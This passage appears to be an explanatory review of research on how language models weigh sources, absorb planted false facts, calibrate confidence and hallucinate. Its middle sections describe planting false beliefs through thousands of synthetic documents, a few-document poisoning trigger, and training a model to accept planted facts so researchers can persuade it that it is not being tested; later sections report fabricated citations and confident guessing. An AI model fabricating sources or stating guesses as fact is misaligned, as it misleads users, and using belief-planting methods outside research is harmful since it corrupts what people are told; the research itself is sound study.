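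Each person in the experiment had a meaningless alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. The training text for the first round contained questions and answers that used only the alias, such as "What did xyz do? Queen", and separate definitions that linked an alias to a name. Each definition began with one of two tags, random six-character strings that represented two sources. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might say that "abc" was Socrates, while the answers about abc described someone who lived in the United Kingdom.

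After this round, the model answered new questions about an alias better if it had trained on a reliable definition than if it had trained with no definition. Unreliable definitions made its answers slightly worse.

The second round contained only definitions, which gave new aliases to new people. Some had the first tag and some the second, but this time all were correct. With no questions to answer, treating the tags differently had no benefit in training, and the model's loss on the two kinds of definition was almost identical. Yet it later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the tag that had been reliable in the first round. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the first round changed how the model learned in the second, although nobody had designed the training to do that.

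The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions with new random strings. It was larger for direct questions about whom an alias stood for.

When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether a definition fitted the answers. But when the tags were right 95% of the time, a wrong definition from the good source influenced the model more than a right definition from the bad one. People make the same kind of mistake when they believe a false report in a reputable newspaper, and it is often a sensible mistake to make.

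The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with size. This may be partly because the model must already know, for example, that Socrates didn't live in the United Kingdom. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found the effect in other language models, including Llama 2 7B, and in a small network that recognises images of digits. In the direct questions about aliases, the effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, which fits the reversal curse.

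One result doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned whom to trust. Some second-round definitions had a third tag that the model had never seen. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly who an alias was, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable one. An ideal reasoner would trust an unknown source less than a reliable one and more than an unreliable one. If the model had learned only to discount the unreliable source, it should have done equally well with the other two tags. The researchers say they are unsure why it didn't. When they combined the two rounds into one, the model did do better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

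The cause of the effect is also uncertain. Training on a definition helps the model answer a question only if it moves the parameters in a direction that also improves the answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the direction from training on a definition was closer to the direction that improves the answer when the definition had the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on that definition. They also considered whether the model stores the tag and uses it when answering, but this seems less likely because a classifier trained on the model's activations couldn't identify which tag had introduced an alias.

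Random tags and invented aliases look little like real web pages, and models were much less sensitive to the source in a test with more natural text. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained models on documents that stated a false fact, and rewrote those documents in several ways. One version named real, well-known people and institutions, another named fictional ones, and a third named none. The models believed the false fact about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the belief on some tests, but it also changed much more of each document.

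This doesn't contradict the experiment with tags, because all the documents agreed and the model had no chance to learn that one kind was unreliable. But it is a good reason not to assume that a claim affects a model more when the text attributes it to a famous university.

### Labelling text with its origin

A model can learn how reliable a source is only if it can identify which documents came from that source, and the text of a web page often doesn't include that information. The simplest solution is to put the page's address in front of the text during training. Allen-Zhu and Li's special token for useful passages was an artificial version of this label.

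Labelling documents with their URLs makes pretraining more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens of text labelled this way matched the average score, over nine tasks, of a model trained on 100 billion tokens of unlabelled text. Labels for topic, format or educational quality gave no such advantage. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that quality labels do help if the scale is fine enough, but that combining them with URLs speeds up learning no more than using either alone.

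*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that random strings worked just as well as real addresses like "wikipedia.org" for labelling training documents by source. The labels seem to help as long as documents from the same source share one. Labelling by source suits web text because a few sites supply much of it. In the collection used for the study, the most common 2% of addresses accounted for 65.1% of the data. The paper's hypothesis is that models may learn to give more weight to documents from useful sources, even when the labels are random.

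Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages, so the researchers knew exactly what there was to learn. Models trained with labels did worse on some tasks because they were less able to infer from a short passage what kind of text it was. This could be a problem for a chat assistant, since people don't type a web address before their questions.

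These studies measure how fast a model learns and how well it does on general tests. They don't show that a model with labels would choose the better source when two sources disagree.

### When the prompt contradicts what the model has learned

A prompt can also contain a false claim. Suppose a user gives a model a recipe that says cakes normally bake at 450 °F, but nearly all of the model's training text says 350 °F. The model could follow the recipe, correct it, or mention both temperatures.

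*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that a model is more likely to follow a supplied passage if the passage is relevant to the question and agrees with what the model already knows. Models also tend to favour passages written by language models and claims that appear often in the prompt. Relevance is a sensible criterion, but it is weak evidence that a passage is true, because someone who wants to mislead a model can easily write a passage that matches the question.

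A model can follow a false document without lastingly believing it. Slocum and colleagues tried to convince Llama 3.3 70B of false facts through its system prompt. They had another model write 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and used the most effective one. The prompted model often used the false fact, for instance by writing the wrong temperature into code for a smart oven. But it often abandoned the fact when told to answer from common sense and first principles, or when a second model argued against the fact over four turns of conversation.

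Sutradhar and Roger found something similar in Qwen3-8B, a smaller model. They placed a false fact between markers in the system prompt and asked questions that depended on it. When the model answered as if the fact were true, it almost always added that the information came from the prompt. On simple questions, it stated the false fact as its own knowledge only 9% of the time.

Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's activations with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how the activations in a middle layer would affect the model's final output and expresses the result as a list of words. They counted how often the list contained words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". These words were much more common when the system prompt contained a false fact than when it was empty. The original model rarely gave answers that treated the fact as true, so they mostly measured this on answers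 written by another model. They got similar results from the prompt alone.

Other measurements of the activations are harder to interpret because the result depends on which classifier, or probe, is used. Slocum and colleagues trained a simple probe to distinguish true statements of general knowledge from false ones. It classified most prompted falsehoods as true, except for the most blatant. A stricter probe, trained to find any difference between planted falsehoods and real facts, could usually tell them apart. The models' behaviour when challenged is therefore stronger evidence that prompted beliefs are shallow.

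Most users would probably want shallow belief here. "The recipe you gave me says 450 °F, but 350 °F is more usual" is a better answer than either temperature alone. A model should also be able to drop a claim from a document when someone points out that the claim is wrong.

Training can remove this caution. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model that would fully accept whatever they put between the markers, so that researchers could, for example, convince it that it was not being tested and then watch how it behaved. They generated about 10,000 false facts and 200 to 500 documents for each, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then trained Qwen3-8B on the documents, putting the relevant fact between the markers before each one. They also included some true facts so that the markers wouldn't become a sign of falsehood. The text between the markers always agreed with the document that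 followed, so the markers worked like a source that had never been wrong.

After training on 100 facts, the model stated facts that were not in its training as its own knowledge in 65% of answers, and this rose to 86% after training on 10,000. It also invented supporting details and dismissed the truth as outdated. Words such as "false" now appeared in the Jacobian lens about as rarely as they did for true facts. However, the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the model accepted facts from other collections less often. It also gave in to objections more easily than models trained on documents about a single false fact.

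In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning where it came from. This raised the model's scores, but they warn that it also makes them less reliable, because a model can learn to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more deeply.

### When two supplied documents disagree

A model that searches the web often receives several pages that contradict each other. If it has no other information about the subject, it has to choose between them based on their sources, report that it can't tell which is right, or use some less sensible method.

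Schuster and colleagues studied what models believe when sources disagree, using 13 open models from four families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 7,440 pairs of descriptions of invented people, places and products. The descriptions in each pair were equally plausible and differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. They formatted each description as a table, so that writing style couldn't affect the result, and showed every pair in both orders. They then measured how much each model's answer changed when they attributed each table to a made-up source.

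The models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and preferred both to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

This ranking seems reasonable as a default, but it isn't right for every question. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more believable on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Institutions also make mistakes and can have reasons to mislead, so no fixed ranking could replace knowledge of the subject.

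Repetition had a much less reasonable effect. Schuster and colleagues paired one table from a government agency with a conflicting claim from social media, and presented the claim in three ways.

| How the model received the social media claim | Average change in preference, compared with one table from one user |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points |
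| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 points |

In the first and third cases, all the models switched from the government's answer to the one from social media. In the second, they kept the government's answer.

An ideal reasoner would treat a second user as a little more evidence and a second copy from the same user as no more evidence. The models did almost the opposite. Adding a second name at the top of a table hardly affected their answers, but repeating the table changed them, even when both copies came from the same user.

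Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and not be influenced by simple repetition weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases didn't eliminate it. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect by up to 79.2%, while the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preference for better sources. It also worked for kinds of sources that weren't in the training examples.

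The source a model says is more credible does not reliably predict which one it will follow. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the preference shown in the model's behaviour, but stronger. In 38, it was significantly in the opposite direction. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models also gave it a low probability, although nothing in the tables could settle the question. OLMo-2 32B gave it 0.2%. Some of the larger models gave it a higher probability, including Qwen2.5 32B, which gave it 59.4% when the tables had no named sources.

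These models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. A newer model that writes out its reasoning might notice that two tables are identical. In this simple test, a program could also remove the duplicate before the model received it, but duplicates are harder to remove when real web pages repeat the same story in different words.

Some fact-checking systems attach a reliability rating to each source before the model reads it. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) tested how five models use such ratings by swapping the labels "high" and "low" while leaving the evidence and source names unchanged. In 49 of 50 comparisons, the models' confidence and their decisions to search further changed in the direction the labels suggested. This is useful if the ratings are accurate, but it means that anyone who can change the ratings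 can change how sure the model is without changing the evidence.

Researchers disagree on what a model should do when its only source is a poor one. In the fact-checking study, the evidence should decide the answer, and a low source rating should only reduce the model's confidence and prompt it to look further. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a media literacy benchmark, is stricter. One of its tasks gives the model a single untrustworthy source that contains an answer, and the model should decline to use it. The first approach seems better for a system that can search for more evidence and the second for one that can't, at least when a wrong answer would do harm.

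### False documents in the training text

A false claim in the training text can have a more lasting effect than one in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues measured this by planting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts fell into four groups, ranging from plausible to absurd. One group concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff, which nothing in its training text could contradict. Another gave false accounts of earlier events. A third consisted of technical claims that sound reasonable, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The last group contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law.

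For each fact, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model then used the description to write 40,000 documents, including academic papers, news articles and textbooks. The researchers trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The models used most of the false facts even when nobody had mentioned them. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F used that temperature in recipes and considered it when estimating what bakeries spend on oven maintenance. Most of the false beliefs also survived challenges that had undone the prompted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles, but this had only a slight effect. In debates, some models tried to persuade their opponent that the false fact was true.

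More reasoning didn't help either. Slocum and colleagues planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. Its answers hardly changed with up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one case, it acknowledged that 350 °F is common advice but still chose the planted 450 °F. This makes sense because a model that checks a planted fact against its memory is relying on the same parameters that the training changed.

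Models held the absurd facts less firmly. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. The probability a model gave a false claim before training was a good predictor of whether the model would adopt it, and accounted for almost 60% of the variation on most measures. Similarly, the stricter probe could distinguish most planted facts from real knowledge, but it missed every false fact about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

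Slocum and colleagues varied the documents to find out what made them effective. Realism hardly mattered, and some documents worked despite obvious gaps such as "[Name Here]". It mattered much more that the documents stated the false fact clearly and didn't contradict each other. Variety made little difference when the questions were direct, but a great deal when the model had to apply the fact to something else. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same with invented biographies, so the conditions that help a model learn a true fact seem to work equally well for a false one.

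The false beliefs usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using more documents for plausible claims, but not for absurd ones. For one absurd claim, belief was 80% when the model trained once on 40,000 documents, but 50% when it trained repeatedly on 2,000.

The training also had side effects. Without the ordinary web pages, the models sometimes brought up the planted subject when it wasn't relevant. One that had learned false information about a drug mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river that doesn't exist.

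An attempt to plant misinformation about a whole subject was much less successful. O'Brien and colleagues had filtered biology with dangerous uses out of a model's corpus, and they hoped that false information would protect the model even better than missing information. They had a language model rewrite scientific documents on the subject in two ways. One version contained errors a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other changed the text drastically and filled it with school-level biology. They added the rewritten documents to midtraining.

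The models were perhaps slightly slower to learn the real subject afterwards, but O'Brien and colleagues found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. In many cases the false documents even raised the models' scores on questions about the subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents taught the models enough vocabulary to guess well on a multiple-choice test. They also think that rewriting each document separately produced inconsistent errors.

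Slocum and colleagues' experiments support that second explanation, because contradictions between documents were among the factors that most weakened a planted belief. The quantity of text may also matter. O'Brien and colleagues used about 24,000 documents for an entire field, whereas Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 for a single fact. The two results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that a developer can plant one coherent falsehood in a model fairly reliably but would find it much harder to replace a whole body of knowledge with a false one.

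Some narrow effects need far fewer documents. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a small number of planted documents could make a model respond abnormally to a particular phrase, and that the number needed hardly increased with model size. Little or no other text contains such a rare phrase and could counteract the planted documents. The result therefore doesn't show that a few documents could change what a model says about a well-known subject, which thousands of other documents describe correctly.

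### Mass-produced web pages

Someone who wants to influence a chatbot but has no access to its training can publish large numbers of web pages and hope they reach it through its training corpus or web search results.

The first route is uncertain and slow. The pages have to get through the developer's filters and deduplication. Even then, they would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens, and later training might weaken whatever the model had learned from them. The figure of 2,000 to 10,000 documents is a poor guide to how many pages this would take, because false documents made up half of the training text in those experiments.

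The second route is quicker, and the tests with repeated tables suggest that it could work. If a search returns one good page and several copies of a false story, a model that responds to repetition may choose the false story. Schuster and colleagues connect their result with a 2024 report from NewsGuard, which rates news sites, about disinformation in chatbots' answers. But they gave their models the repeated claim directly, whereas a search engine may rank such pages too low for a chatbot to read them.

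A false claim in a chatbot's answer also doesn't show that mass publication put it there. A small audit published in 2025 in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* examined chatbots' references to websites linked to Russian disinformation and found little evidence that mass publication was responsible. It suggested that chatbots may cite such sites when few reliable pages cover the question. That would fit the experiments with planted facts, in which falsehoods were easiest to plant when nothing else in the corpus contradicted them. If so, publishing reliable pages on neglected subjects might protect chatbots better than trying to remove every false page.

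## Can a system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Suppose a traveller asks a language model when the last train home leaves on a Sunday, and it answers 11:15 pm. It might give this answer 40% confidence, which is a good estimate if about 40% of the answers it gives at that confidence are right. It might check the answer and find that 11:15 is the weekday time. Or it might detect that it needs the Sunday timetable.

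A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which days are more likely to be rainy. A bookkeeper may see that two totals don't match without knowing which receipt is missing. Researchers therefore need a separate test for each ability.

### Measuring confidence

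To measure calibration, researchers group a model's answers by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. The table shows this comparison for an invented model that answered 50 questions.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

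(10 × 0 + 20 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.20) / 50 = 0.12

A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. A model that gave all 50 answers a confidence of 62% would also score 0, because 31 of them are right, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone find the wrong ones.

A score called AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence assigned at random scores 0.5 on average, and perfect separation scores 1. The model in the table scores 0.58, so its confidence is only slightly better than chance for finding errors.

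The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The model in the table scores 0.25, the same as it would have scored by giving every answer a confidence of 50%.

### Semantic entropy

Asking a model the same question several times can also reveal its uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

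Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. It groups answers that differ only in wording, such as "1912" and "It opened in 1912", and counts them as one. Usually another model does the grouping, putting two answers together if each implies the other.

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked what year a town's library opened. Five answers mean 1912, three mean 1921 and two mean 1908, and no two have the same wording. The semantic entropy is:

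−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

If the program had treated each wording as a different answer, the result would have been ln 10, or about 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers. If all ten answers had meant 1912, the result would have been 0.

Semantic entropy can detect that a model is guessing, but not that it has learned something false. The library may really have opened in 1921. If one website gave the year as 1912 and many others copied it, the model could answer 1912 all ten times, and its semantic entropy would be 0, just as it would be if 1912 were correct. The same would happen with the models that Slocum and colleagues trained to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F, if they gave that temperature every time.

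### The claim that models mostly know what they know

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* that three well-known models of the time, T5, BART and GPT-2, were poorly calibrated when answering questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) were more optimistic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which tested Anthropic's base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters.

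The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt contained a few solved examples. But when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

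They then had the models judge their own answers. Each model got its answer back as a "proposed answer" and had to say whether it was true or false. The probability it gave to "true" was its confidence. This was usually close to 50% for right and wrong answers alike when the prompt contained no examples, but adding examples made it reasonably well calibrated. Including four other attempts at the same question improved the judgement further, at least for short answers. Answers that the largest model gave a probability above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall. A model recognised smaller models' errors more easily than its own, perhaps because it tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

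Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before attempting a question, whether they could answer it. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, for example, they trained the model on 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86. On a different task, predicting the last word of a passage, the same model scored only 0.61. That rose to 0.85 when the training included this task and others.

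A model could predict its own success well by learning which questions are hard for everyone, without knowing anything about itself. To check for self-knowledge, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with similar ability but different pretraining data. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's. This is evidence of some self-knowledge, but most of what such a model learns may be about which questions are hard.

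### How well recent models do

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., *Nature*, 2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. It also tested a simple check in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers are consistent, and abstains (declines to answer) if they aren't. The results in the table are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

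| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Without the check, three of the models answered almost everything, and only Claude Opus 4.5 abstained often. The check removed about two thirds of the other three models' errors, along with some right answers. Those models therefore had a useful signal of their own uncertainty that they didn't use by default.

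The researchers then told the models how they would score each answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero only when:

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. All four models abstained more when the penalty was higher, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, their average scores without the check were negative, so they would have done better by never answering. These are 2025 models and newer ones may do better, but the problem had not gone away as models became more capable.

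How well a model's confidence predicts its accuracy can also depend on where the confidence figure comes from. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model picks it out of 24. The probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its chosen move averaged 97%, but only 53% of the moves were right. Asking the model separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one reduced the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.15, but the AUROC was still only 0.65.

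A model's own uncertainty may be too weak a sign of error to be useful to a human partner. In an experiment with 210 people, Poelitz and colleagues found that participants who saw only the model's usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong moves. Adding a precise description of the chosen piece, and an expression of doubt when the move was wrong, reduced this to 36%. But the researchers had used the correct answers to decide when to express doubt. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, the warnings could do more harm than good.

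### Knowing what is missing

A system can't work out what it needs from low confidence alone. A shopping program may be unsure because it has found 50 similar shirts, or because the user hasn't given a size. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) asks models for one figure for their confidence in the next action and another for their doubt that the request is complete.

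Matsnev tests this by leaving necessary details out of half the tasks and measuring F1, which is high only if the system recognises most of the incomplete requests and rarely flags a complete one. On simulated household tasks, averaged over five models, the two-figure method improved F1 by 73% over one method that asks for a single confidence figure and by 36% over another.

This measures whether a system recognises that something is missing. To test whether it knows which fact is missing, a researcher would also have to supply the fact it names and see whether the answer improves. Kadavath and colleagues instead gave a model a document relevant to the question and found that it then rated itself more likely to be able to answer, although its training in making these estimates had included no documents. The model could recognise useful information, but the experiment didn't require it to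 say what information it lacked.

The puzzle experiments suggest that recent models often fail to detect when a description doesn't distinguish one piece from another. With GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, vaguer instructions raised both the error rate and the models' stated uncertainty. But when other pieces also fitted the description, errors rose from 19% to 50% while stated uncertainty hardly changed, so the models seemed to have little basis for requesting the missing detail.

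### What training does to confidence

Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, as with Berlin and Hamburg in the earlier example. Kalai and colleagues argue more generally that if a model could lower its loss by raising or lowering a whole group of its probabilities, training hasn't reached a minimum. This calibration is to the text, so it doesn't prevent errors that the text repeats.

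Post-training is optimized for other goals and can distort these probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues also found that a model trained on human feedback was badly overconfident, but they could largely correct this by raising the temperature setting, which makes probabilities less extreme. At their temperature of 2.5, a 99% probability in a choice between two answers becomes about 86%.

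In a choice like this, changing the temperature doesn't change which answers have the highest confidence, so the model must have kept much of the information about which were likely to be right. The same temperature adjustment worked on three tests. But Kadavath and colleagues warn that longer reinforcement learning might do damage that this kind of adjustment can't repair.

One probable cause of overconfidence is that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out. A reward model trained on their choices learns the same preference, and so does the language model trained with it.

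Fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts may also encourage it to make up answers. According to Kalai and colleagues, a 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and others found that training on new information reduced false answers at first but later increased them. This is likely because a model trained to answer questions whose answers it doesn't know learns to answer whether or not it knows.

### Why a model guesses

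Researchers call a plausible but false statement by a model a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would cause some hallucinations even if every sentence in the corpus were true. They do this by comparing two tasks, producing valid answers and telling valid answers from invalid ones. Somewhat simplified, their result is:

error rate when answering ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − (valid answers / invalid answers) − miscalibration

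Suppose the corpus never gives a certain person's birthday. A model has no pattern from which to infer it, so it can't do better than chance at telling the right date from the wrong ones, and its classification error rate is 0.5. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the model is perfectly calibrated and imitates text in which people always give a date, its error rate when answering is at least 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or about 99%.

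Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus. Many one-off facts suggest that the corpus leaves out many others, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect that there are many more to find. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier version of the result as an approximate equality, in which a calibrated model hallucinates at roughly the rate at which unseen facts occur.

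A calibrated model can produce false answers while its probabilities still show that it is uncertain. If it gives every day of the year a probability of 1/365, its uncertainty appears in the spread of its answers, which semantic entropy measures. The model hallucinates when it picks one date and states it as fact.

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but most tests give no credit for that. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

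When a test does not penalize errors, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than no answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every SimpleQA question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. The paper proposes keeping the existing tests but stating the penalty for errors in each question.

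### Is scoring really to blame?

A test used only to compare finished models doesn't change their parameters. OpenAI accepts in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, that tests don't directly cause hallucinations. They influence models indirectly, because developers choose data, methods and models that lead to good scores. Automatic rewards in reinforcement learning can encourage hallucinations more directly, because they often count "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

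Changing a model's incentives does change its behavior. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded Qwen3-8B equally for a correct answer and for admitting uncertainty. Before this training, the model rarely abstained on PopQA, the test about obscure subjects, and 22.3% of its answers were right. Afterwards, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions and was right on 40.2% of the rest. Out of every 100 questions, it answered about 18 correctly and 27 incorrectly, and declined the other 55. It made far fewer errors but also gave somewhat fewer correct answers. The model could have earned the full reward by always abstaining, so this balance must also depend on the rest of the training.

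*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for abstaining and varied the size of the reward. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Both results show that training can make models more likely to abstain, but neither shows that benchmark scoring had made them less likely to do so.

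Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for more direct evidence of a link between rewards and fabrication. The experiments compared base models with their post-trained versions on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also increased fabrication much more in the post-trained models than in the base models, by 47.8 percentage points in the main analysis. A score based only on surface features was higher for the post-trained answers 86% of the time, mostly because they contained more citations.

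This looks like the result of training that rewarded answers for seeming well sourced. But Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it didn't. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including requests for sources they didn't have. Naboulsi concludes that rewards are a possible but unproven cause, since nobody changed the reward during training.

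A different objection is that some errors aren't guesses. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, though the car has to be there. Hu and colleagues gave models from four companies 500 everyday questions with a similar trap, and error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%.

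Hu and colleagues also asked models which of two similar scientists fitted a description. Many models chose the wrong one, even though they answered questions about the relevant facts correctly when asked separately. Hu and colleagues explain this as a common association overriding a less common but decisive detail. Their mathematical argument assumes much of this explanation, because it makes the choice depend on frequencies in the training text, but their tests document the behaviour itself well. Penalties for wrong answers would do little to prevent such errors if the model is confident in them.

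Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct output as a hallucination, which seems to include "I don't know", while Kalai and colleagues count only false statements.

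### Can a model correct itself?

Detecting an error is useful only if the system can then abstain or find a better answer. In 2023, several studies reported that models improved their answers when asked to review them. Jie Huang and colleagues challenged these results the same year in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They found that some of the improvements had depended on using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Without access to the correct answers, models often became less accurate on reasoning problems after reviewing their work.

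A model can lose accuracy by reviewing its own answers if it can't reliably tell which ones are wrong. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. When it reviews them all, it corrects 6 of the 30 wrong answers but changes 7 of the 70 right ones to wrong ones, so it ends up with 69 right. If an outside check identifies the wrong answers and the model revises only those, it corrects the same 6 and ends up with 76.

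This is consistent with the finding by Kadavath and colleagues that models can judge their own answers better than chance. A model that gives an answer a low probability may still have no better answer. In the SimpleQA experiment, using two answers to decide when to abstain removed between a third and two thirds of the errors. But when the models had to choose the better of two answers and couldn't abstain, accuracy rose by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

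Later models learned through training to check their work. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of attempts, with an extra reward when the second improved on the first. The models could then correct some of their own mistakes in mathematics and programming without outside help, although they had still needed an outside signal during training.

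Models that write out their reasoning can also avoid some errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word, checked each letter and correctly counted one. Asking V3 more often and choosing its most common answer wouldn't have helped, since none of the ten was right.

A model asked about the letters in a word can find the answer by working more carefully, because the letters are in the question. It can't work out a birthday that way if the date isn't in its parameters. Checking also doesn't protect against false facts the model has learned. Slocum and colleagues found that extra reasoning failed to dislodge false facts they had planted. For errors like these, the model needs a source or a test that doesn't depend on the same parameters.

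## Does a system that monitors its own errors come to seek information?

A system that can detect possible errors doesn't automatically seek information about them. A spell-checker, for example, underlines words that aren't in its dictionary, but it never looks them up elsewhere or asks the writer what they mean.

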